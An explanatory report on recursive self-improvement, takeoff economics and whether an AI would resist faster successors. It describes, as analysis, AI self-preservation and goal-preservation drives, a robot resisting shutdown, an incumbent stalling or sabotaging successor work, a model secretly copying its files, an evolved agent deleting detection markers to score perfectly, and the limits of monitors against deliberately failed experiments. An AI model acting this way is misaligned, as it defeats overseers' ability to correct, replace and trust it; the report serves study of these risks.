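# Would a capable AI feel threatened by faster successors? Self-improvement, takeoff and rivalry between AI systems

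## The question and the ideas behind it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to make better AI systems, which then help to make even better ones. The idea is almost as old as the electronic computer. Its proponents hold that this process could take machines from roughly human ability to far beyond it, perhaps very fast, in a period known as takeoff. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) defines recursive self-improvement broadly. His definition covers cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where AI does all of it, whether a system edits its own files or builds an entirely new system. On that definition, the process has already begun in a small way. AI has helped to find better algorithms for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and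 it helps to write the code of new AI systems. Ord adds that leading AI companies increasingly talk of having an AI system do more of the work of building its successor.

Much of the worry about takeoff rests on the claim that people who build a machine more capable than themselves cannot be sure it will share their goals, and may be unable to stop it if it does not. An AI that could build a more capable AI would seem to be in the same position. If humans should fear an AI more capable than themselves, should an AI fear a more capable successor, and if so, would it build one? The law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AIs able to improve themselves would have very good reasons not to, and that these are the reasons humans already have for caution about AI.

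In this report, the incumbent is the existing AI system, which may help build its successor. The successor is the faster or more capable system that replaces or outgrows the incumbent, whether trained from scratch or made by modifying the incumbent.

### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1951), in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, guessed that a machine would probably overtake man intellectually once it could do its own programming. Later writers quote the version in his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably"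 follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good moved quickly from one better machine to an explosion. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), spelled out the steps in between. Suppose humans build a machine more intelligent than they are. It is better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that humans can design. Humans designed the first machine, so it can design one more intelligent than itself. The next machine can do the same, and so on. Chalmers notes that the whole series depends on a condition, "If every machine in turn does what it is capable of".

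Good's reasoning concerns what an ultraintelligent machine *could* design, but an explosion happens only if each machine actually designs a better one. Chalmers accounts for this by adding "absent defeaters" to each step of his argument. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He names disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war, for example, might remove the means to build the next machine. Disinclination removes only the motive, as when an incumbent could build its successor but would rather not.

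In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine "can be put to work" designing a better one. Humans supply the motive in this account, and the machine needs no wish beyond following their instructions. In the abstract of his 1965 paper, Good predicted that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, but he gave no reason there why they would choose to.

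If humans order the machine to build its successor and it complies, its view of the successor doesn't affect the outcome. Its view starts to matter when it is independent enough to refuse, stall or deliberately do the work badly, or when nobody gave the order.

Opinion on the explosion has long been divided. The philosopher David Thorstad, who is sceptical of it, lists Chalmers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and several other prominent figures among its defenders, and describes the AI researchers who endorse it as a "nontrivial minority". Researchers have studied the question of motive much less. Salib surveyed the academic literature and found only one earlier paper, by the economist Joshua Gans, that formally examined whether an AI able to improve itself would have an incentive to do so.

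### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the usual answer to the question of motive in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Two of these are the drive to improve oneself and the drive to keep one's goals unchanged.

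*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, argues that almost any goal gives a powerful intelligent system a strong reason to improve its own software and hardware. It defines an intelligent system as anything that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whatever the goal or the kind of program. Most actions help such a system once, but a more efficient algorithm or a faster way of learning makes it better at its task for the rest of its existence. Omohundro doubted that designers could prevent these changes. A system with no access to its own code would treat the barrier as one more problem to solve, and a system given a revulsion against changing itself might build a separate agent to do the modified computations for it.

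The second drive is to protect the system's goals from change, and it follows from the same premise. Omohundro describes a system's goals with a utility function, a term from economics for a rule that assigns each possible outcome a number according to how desirable it is. A system judges every plan by its current utility function, so it has reason to guard that function against change. For example, if an agent that loves books acquired the goal of burning them, through an accident or a malicious suggestion, nearly everything it did afterwards would be a disaster by its earlier standards. Omohundro allows a few exceptions. In one, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent deliberately adds a desire for retribution to its goals and lets others see it, because the threat will deter them.

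These two drives can conflict, because rewriting itself is both the best way for a system to become more capable and the most direct way to damage its goals by accident. Omohundro noted that a change that subtly alters the system's goals might make it behave badly throughout its entire future, as judged by its current goals. The system couldn't count on undoing the mistake, because, as Salib points out, a successor with altered goals would want to preserve them.

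Omohundro nevertheless expected AI systems to choose self-improvement. He thought they would study themselves in detail, write down their goals explicitly, deliberate carefully and then proceed. He called self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature" and cited the human self-improvement industry, which he put at $8 billion, as an example. The comparison is weak because few people who buy a book on better habits expect it to change their values. A more serious basis for his view is the assumption that a system can understand itself well enough to tell a safe change from a harmful one. Any goals in a modern neural network are spread across billions of numerical parameters that nobody can yet fully interpret. Much of the disagreement between Omohundro and Salib is about whether an AI could interpret them any better.

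### Four terms

Alignment means making a system pursue the goals its maker intends. It often fails in small ways. Salib recounts an experiment in which researchers trained AI players on a video game and penalised them for being killed, in order to encourage good play. Some of the players instead found complicated sequences of moves that crashed the game just before they would have lost. The maker can also be an AI, so an AI that builds another AI has its own alignment problem.

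The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Most later writers use the version in Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. One of his examples is a highly intelligent machine whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely such a machine is or how easily an engineer could give a powerful system one goal rather than another.

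Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different goals give a system the same subgoals. Omohundro's lecture gives the best-known kind of example, a robot that cares only about chess. The robot can't play if someone turns it off, so it has reason to resist being turned off, even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving. Bostrom's list of such subgoals includes self-preservation and what he calls goal-content integrity, which is Omohundro's second drive.

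Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. In an example from Salib, researchers rewarded an AI for opening locked chests in a virtual world. Each chest needed a key, and during training there were always more chests than keys, so the AI succeeded by picking up every key in sight. The researchers then moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests. It still gathered all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were now useless, because it had learned to value the keys themselves.

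Together, these ideas form the standard argument for why humans should worry about AI. A highly capable AI may not have friendly goals. Even a careful maker who rewards the right thing may get a system that cares about something else, and a capable system with the wrong goals will tend to protect itself and gather resources in ways that harm other people. None of these premises depends on the maker being human, so Salib can apply the same argument to an incumbent AI.

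### Faster, better or more numerous

A successor can be more capable than the incumbent in several ways. It may do the same thinking faster, finishing a week of the incumbent's work in an hour, with the same mistakes. It may reason better and reach conclusions the incumbent never would, however long it ran. Or it may run as ten thousand copies that divide up a large job, though none is cleverer than the original. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls the extreme versions speed superintelligence, quality superintelligence and collective superintelligence. Chalmers similarly distinguishes a speed explosion, an intelligence explosion and a population explosion. He treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence, and either explosion could in principle happen without the other.

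A successor that reasons better poses a different risk to an incumbent AI than one that is only a copy or runs faster. Better reasoning usually comes from further training, which can change a system's goals as well as its abilities. A copy, or the same program on faster hardware, starts out with the incumbent's goals, but the two may still conflict if a goal refers to the system itself. For example, two systems that each aim to be the winner of the same chess game are rivals even if they are identical.

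### What "feel threatened" can mean

Talking about an AI's fears makes it easy to assume that an artificial mind would have the passions of an evolved animal, a mistake Bostrom warns against. People readily talk about machines this way, as when they say that a car didn't want to start. Bostrom also objects to Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge that willpower may or may not resist. He notes that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

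Saying that an AI feels threatened by its successor may mean only that it acts as if the successor endangers its goals. It might refuse to help build the successor, delay the work, hide information or try to disable the new system. To do so, it needs goals that extend into the future, enough understanding of its situation to predict what the successor would do, and some way to act on that prediction. The phrase may also mean that the AI experiences fear, which raises the question of whether it has experiences at all.

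Salib's argument depends only on how an AI behaves. He writes that readers can take all his references to an AI's fears, beliefs and reasons as metaphors without harming the argument, since a system that plans in pursuit of an objective will act as if it had them. Chalmers likewise measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. The distinction between behaviour and feeling also matters in experiments where researchers tell a model that they are about to replace it. A model that writes that it is afraid may only be repeating a pattern from human text, while one that secretly copies its files to another server has acted as if threatened, whether or not it feels anything.

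### Different goals and obsolescence

An incumbent AI could lose out to a successor in two ways. The successor might have other goals and use its greater ability to pursue them at the incumbent's expense. Or the humans in charge might switch the incumbent off because they no longer need it, which could happen even if the two systems had identical goals.

People tend to treat death and defeat as the same thing because the two usually happen together for humans, but for software they can happen separately. Bostrom argues that keeping its final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival for an artificial agent, which may be able to change bodies or make exact duplicates of itself and so has less reason to care about any particular body or copy.

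Suppose an incumbent AI's only goal is to eliminate malaria. Its makers train a successor that has the same goal and is far better at achieving it, and then they delete the incumbent. By its own standards the incumbent has lost nothing, and it ought to welcome the change. Now suppose the successor cares about sales of a malaria drug instead, and the makers keep the incumbent running alongside it. The incumbent is not at risk of deletion, but it has good reason to object. Salib makes the first point in a footnote, where he says that an AI that had solved alignment might still face replacement but might gladly accept it if the successor were perfectly aligned to its highest priorities.

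Omohundro's argument that the chess robot would resist being turned off works well when nothing takes its place. If a stronger player is ready to take over, whether the robot would resist depends on exactly what it values. A robot whose goal is for chess games to be won has no reason to resist, but one whose goal is to win them itself has as much reason as before. A robot would also have reason to resist if its designers or its training had made its own survival one of its final goals. Whether an AI has reason to fear being replaced therefore depends on a detail of its goals that its makers may never have thought to specify.

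## How AI systems can improve AI systems

An AI system's reason to object to a successor also depends on how much of the system the successor keeps. Improvements range from those that leave the system almost unchanged to those that replace it entirely. A model consists of parameters, or weights, whose values are set during training. It also needs software to direct it, and code and chips to run it. An AI can help to improve any of these, or help to train a different model.

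### Rewriting the software around a model

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent that can work through a long task, engineers surround it with a program called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model its instructions, lets it run commands and edit files, feeds the results back to it and determines when the model stops. The scaffold is ordinary code, so a model that can write code can rewrite it.

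The Darwin Gödel Machine is a system built to improve itself. It is named after the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier idea for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never available for real software, so Jenny Zhang and colleagues replaced them with trial and error in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025).

The system starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, and those that score well are more likely to be picked. A model reads the record of the parent's failed tasks and proposes a change. The parent then makes that change to a copy of its own code, and the system tests the copy on programming problems. Copies that still work as coding agents join the archive and may become parents.

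After 80 turns, the best agent solved 50% of the problems that Zhang and colleagues used from SWE-bench, a test built from real bugs in public software, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the useful changes were mundane, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or producing several solutions and picking the best. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, or roughly four hours a turn, and cost about $22,000.

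The weights of the underlying model never changed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out in its survey of such experiments that part of the search procedure also stayed fixed. The system therefore got better at using a fixed model, and that model limited how far it could improve.

The agents' improvement also depended entirely on the test used to score them. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve an agent that would stop falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect those claims.

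An agent improved in this way is the existing model with better tools and instructions. New instructions can direct it to different tasks, but they don't change any goals that training put into its weights.

### Speeding up the code and the chips

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, improves programs, including some that Google's models depend on. Alexander Novikov and colleagues describe it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a test that scores any version automatically. AlphaEvolve gives some of the better versions so far to Gemini, Google's family of language models, which generates edits. AlphaEvolve then runs and scores each edited program and stores the promising ones for the next round.

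Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. It has to cut the matrices into tiles that fit in the chip's fast memory, and the best way to cut them depends on their size. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing the tiles that made the kernel 23% faster on average. The kernel does only part of the computation in training, so Gemini's total training time fell by just 1%. The search took days, whereas engineers had needed months for such work.

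Another program written by AlphaEvolve assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres and recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from the design of an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips. Google's engineers checked the change and added it to the design of a future chip. New code can go into use as soon as it passes its tests, but a new chip takes years to design and manufacture.

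Making code faster is well suited to automation because speed is easy to measure. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes one test of this in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and repeats it with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a real training speed-up, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Comparing models on the same code is more informative.

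This route doesn't change the existing model, because faster code produces the same answers sooner. In AlphaEvolve's case, the 1% saving went to later Gemini models, so the version that had proposed the edits didn't benefit.

### Training the model further

Developers can also adjust an existing model's weights, often using the model's own output. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model checks the answers, and training adjusts the weights so that successful attempts become more likely. An AI can also write the problems and the training code, and watch the run for faults. A round of training may take hours for a small model and weeks for a leading one. Developers then test the updated model on problems it has not seen in training and check whether its behaviour has changed in other ways.

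AI systems already do some of this work on other models. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. They point out that this contribution does not appear in OpenAI's 81-page technical document on GPT-5.6 Sol.

In another experiment, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. On the company's scale, 0% was the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% was that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem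 and written the scoring rules. Their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

The trained model keeps its design and most of its knowledge, but its weights are different, and its goals may be too. Kirgis and colleagues cite emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one kind of harmful or risky answer can lead it to misbehave in unrelated areas. The old weights are a file, and if the developers keep it, they can run the old model again alongside its successor.

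### Training a new model

A new model starts with random weights. Its developers choose a design, gather training data and run the training on a very large number of chips, often for months. Most of the research comes before this training. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers think of an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, look for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and add the ideas that work to a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. After the run, the developers test the finished model's abilities and safety.

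A company can prepare several models at once, so new models can follow one another more quickly than the length of this process suggests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

A model trained from scratch uses none of the incumbent's weights, but the incumbent may still influence it by writing some of its code and training text. The successor's goals come from a new training process, which may not reproduce the incumbent's goals. The incumbent can keep running after the successor is finished, so the two may exist at the same time with different goals.

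### How much of the work AI does now

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that most evidence consists of benchmark scores, which may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. It proposes direct measures instead, such as the share of research spending that goes on capital. The companies hold most of the data for such measures and have also done most of the measuring.

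By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines added to production code that the company's records attribute to Claude. It is conservative, because the records have gaps and automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code.

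Two figures from Anthropic probably overstate how much AI speeds up its work. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

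OpenAI's researchers rely on agents just as heavily. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, a ratio that had been below one until June. This measures the agents' running time, not their results. In September, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the preceding six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

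Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from September 2026, instead rates the role that AI plays in each piece of work, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, which Anthropic describes as work that Claude "leads". Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5.

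Claude did much of the rating as well. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, Anthropic sampled 20% of its work each week in July, and an agent based on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to be explained by generous ratings, but the exact level is less reliable. Even a perfect count of tasks could be misleading, because a few decisions about what to try next may matter more than thousands of routine jobs.

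### Whether AI can choose what to research

Anthropic tested how well Claude chooses the next step in research. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had followed an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. This sample favours the models because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' steps only about 20% of the time.

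Kirgis and colleagues set a much harder test. They obtained the research questions behind two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it learned from. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

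They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature and done all the engineering, which included repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' own, but they gave up good ideas after small, weak tests. The agent on the first question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent on the second tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal would work. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both runs ended with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

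The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the work. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so a poor scaffold is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Stronger models have since come out, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

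Other AI systems have had papers accepted. One of three manuscripts from AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues give little weight to such cases because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes, and because peer review is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second round of review would reject about half of the accepted papers.

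How much these failures matter depends on how much of AI progress needs original research. Anthropic argues that most of it is incremental work, in which people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and that Claude is already good at this. In the company's view, AI could speed up progress a great deal even if it never learns to pick good problems. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading companies is incremental. If most of it is, as Anthropic argues, agents that would fail as independent scientists could still do most of the work on their successors.

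### How much faster the work goes

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Allowing for other sources of error, METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

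METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. By METR's central estimates, AI alone had not quite doubled Anthropic's pace. Staff told METR that AI advanced research mainly as an assistant, not through fully autonomous work.

Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up had been lower than METR's. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, notes that Anthropic put it at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model in September. The estimate in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was about 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model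 made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not carry over to a whole company.

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers go faster. The index also covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier comparison period. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that AI companies give it free use of their models.

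Even if the pace of AI progress doubles, it will not necessarily keep rising. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimated in September that the feedback from AI improving AI was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself.

A current AI system that objected to its successor would already have chances to interfere, since it writes most of the code and could write some of it badly. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. A monitor checks each of their actions before it takes effect, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviews the records afterwards and passes about 50 cases a week to people. This kind of monitoring is better suited to catching forbidden actions than experiments that an agent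 has deliberately designed to fail.

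## When the feedback loop accelerates

The faster pace METR found at Anthropic could level off after a single gain, or it could compound. If it levels off, each successor is only somewhat better than the last, and an incumbent AI has time to anticipate its successors. If it compounds, far more capable systems arrive soon after the incumbent.

### Chalmers's extra premise

Good gave no reason to think that each new machine would be *much* better than the last. In his 2010 paper, Chalmers filled this gap with the proportionality thesis, the premise that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. On this premise, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer will design a machine at least 10% more intelligent than itself.

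Without this premise, the series can continue forever with little total improvement. In Chalmers's example, a gain of 10% might lead to a gain of 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would design a better one, as Good expected, but the total gain would be only about 21%, so there would be no explosion.

Chalmers supported the premise by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Turing's abilities were not so far above average on the scale of all possible minds, yet he helped to invent the computer. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that growth assumptions of this sort have too little support. A comparison between two humans at one moment in history, when many basic ideas about computing had yet to be discovered, cannot show that the same relation holds at every step from human ability to something far beyond it. In Chalmers's defence,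 the relation has to hold only until machines are far more capable than humans. Whether it holds that long depends on how large the gains are, which economists have since tried to measure.

### Jones's equation

Cunningham and colleagues start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth through new ideas. Applied to AI, the equation is:

rate of improvement in A = L^λ × A^(1−β)

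A is algorithmic efficiency. If researchers can train a model to a given level with a third of the computing power they used to need, A has tripled. L is the amount of research labour, and λ is how strongly the rate of improvement responds to L. Doubling the number of researchers often less than doubles the rate of progress, because people working in parallel repeat one another's work.

The exponent on A combines two opposite effects. Better algorithms can make further discoveries easier, but they also use up the easy ones. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives examples of gains that AI researchers have already made and can't repeat, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

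This exponent is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. If it is 0.5, then by the time A has quadrupled, improvements arrive twice as fast, but A is four times as large, so its percentage growth rate has halved. At an elasticity of 1 the growth rate stays the same, and above 1 it rises. The table shows how many months each doubling of A would take if the first took a year and the number of researchers never changed.

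| Total elasticity | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 | fades |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | stays steady |
| 1.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | accelerates |

Cunningham and colleagues call the last case self-sustaining acceleration, because progress keeps speeding up without more staff or computing power from outside. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. At an elasticity of 1.5, for example, an endless series of doublings would in theory take about 41 months. No physical system can grow to infinity, so the elasticity would have to fall at some point.

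Economists have found elasticities well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. Progress in those industries stayed steady only because they kept adding researchers. Studies of software and of AI algorithms have also found values below 1, but they leave out any help from AI.

### The condition with AI in the loop

With AI, better algorithms can speed up their own improvement in a second way, by producing a more capable model that helps find the next algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it. For example, if algorithms that are 1% better raise capability by 0.5%, and each 1% of capability speeds up improvement by 0.8%, the loop contributes 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues add this to the original elasticity. If that was 0.5, the total is 0.9, and progress still fades, but more slowly than before. An AI can therefore contribute to its successors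 without making progress accelerate.

To connect this to data, they combine staff, AI agents and the computing power used for experiments into one quantity, research effort. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration then becomes a product of three terms:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, measured over a period of steady progress. This ratio already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. With a return of 1, algorithms become twice as efficient each time research effort doubles. The middle term is how much more research gets done when the available AI improves, and the last is how much the AI improves when its algorithms become more efficient.

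### The calibration

To calculate the return to research, Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They assume that research effort also tripled each year, because in recent years the leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Since efficiency and effort grew at the same rate, the return is 1.

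Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines models' scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7. Across models, each doubling of the computing power used in training is associated with a rise of about 4.5 points, or a response of about 6.5 in the units of the condition. This figure measures the response to more computing power, but the researchers assume that better algorithms have the same effect, since halving the computing power a model needs is like doubling the amount available.

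If the return is 1 and the response of capability is 6.5, the middle term must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. That means one more point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. If Anthropic's researchers got 15% more done after switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, the company would be at the threshold.

Only a crude check is available. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above that model, and Anthropic's staff have since reported the fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which makes the product of the three terms a little under 0.6. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold.

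Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is very likely too high. The fourfold gain was the staff's own estimate, and technical workers in a wider METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the 16 points would be only about 4% a point. People's own tasks are also only part of research, so an engineer who writes code four times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. The calculation also combines figures for two models, since the staff were judging Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

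The response may also be rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An average over 16 points can hide such a rise. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be more than 17% a point, which is above the threshold.

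The return to research is no more certain. One estimate, published by Epoch AI in 2026, is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every part of the process is counted. Changing only this figure in the calculation lowers the threshold to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. Using an estimate of 2.5-fold a year for the largest models raises it to about 18%. The companies have not published how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, so outsiders cannot properly calculate how fast research effort has grown. It is reasonable to conclude from the numbers that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration in 2026, but changing one input is enough to reverse that conclusion.

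The speed of progress can't settle the matter either. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derived a closely related threshold from equations in which each improvement takes time to speed up research. He calls the quantity a reproduction number, and it works much like a disease's. Above 1, each gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and below 1 the effect dies away. Extra chips or staff can make progress very fast even when the number is below 1, while a system just above 1 may at first speed up too slowly for anyone to notice. Because companies learn from one another, a group of them in Burtsev's model can be above the threshold together even if each is below it alone.

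### If AI did all the research

The calibration describes research in which people still do an important part of the work. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers what would follow if AI could do all of it. Eth and Davidson argue that better software might be enough for an explosion, because it raises performance on existing chips. This is their reply to sceptics, who often doubt that AI could design and build better chips fast enough.

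Full automation simplifies the condition. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. As long as nothing else runs short, research effort grows in step with software. The last two terms together then equal 1, so whether progress accelerates depends only on whether the return to research is above 1. Eth and Davidson estimate this return at between 1 and 4. Other published estimates are mostly lower, and one based on computer chess is 0.83.

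In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Eth and Davidson, calculated how a return somewhat above 1 would affect the pace of progress. They took central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 from three fields of AI research and averaged the underlying figures. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

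For two of the three fields, the uncertainty range extends below 1, where progress would fade. Chan and colleagues also explain why the estimates may be too high. The estimates come from years when computing power grew very quickly, and some algorithms help much only when there is a lot of it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might find fewer such improvements. But most of the estimates ignore progress made after the main training run, such as better scaffolds, so they may also be too low.

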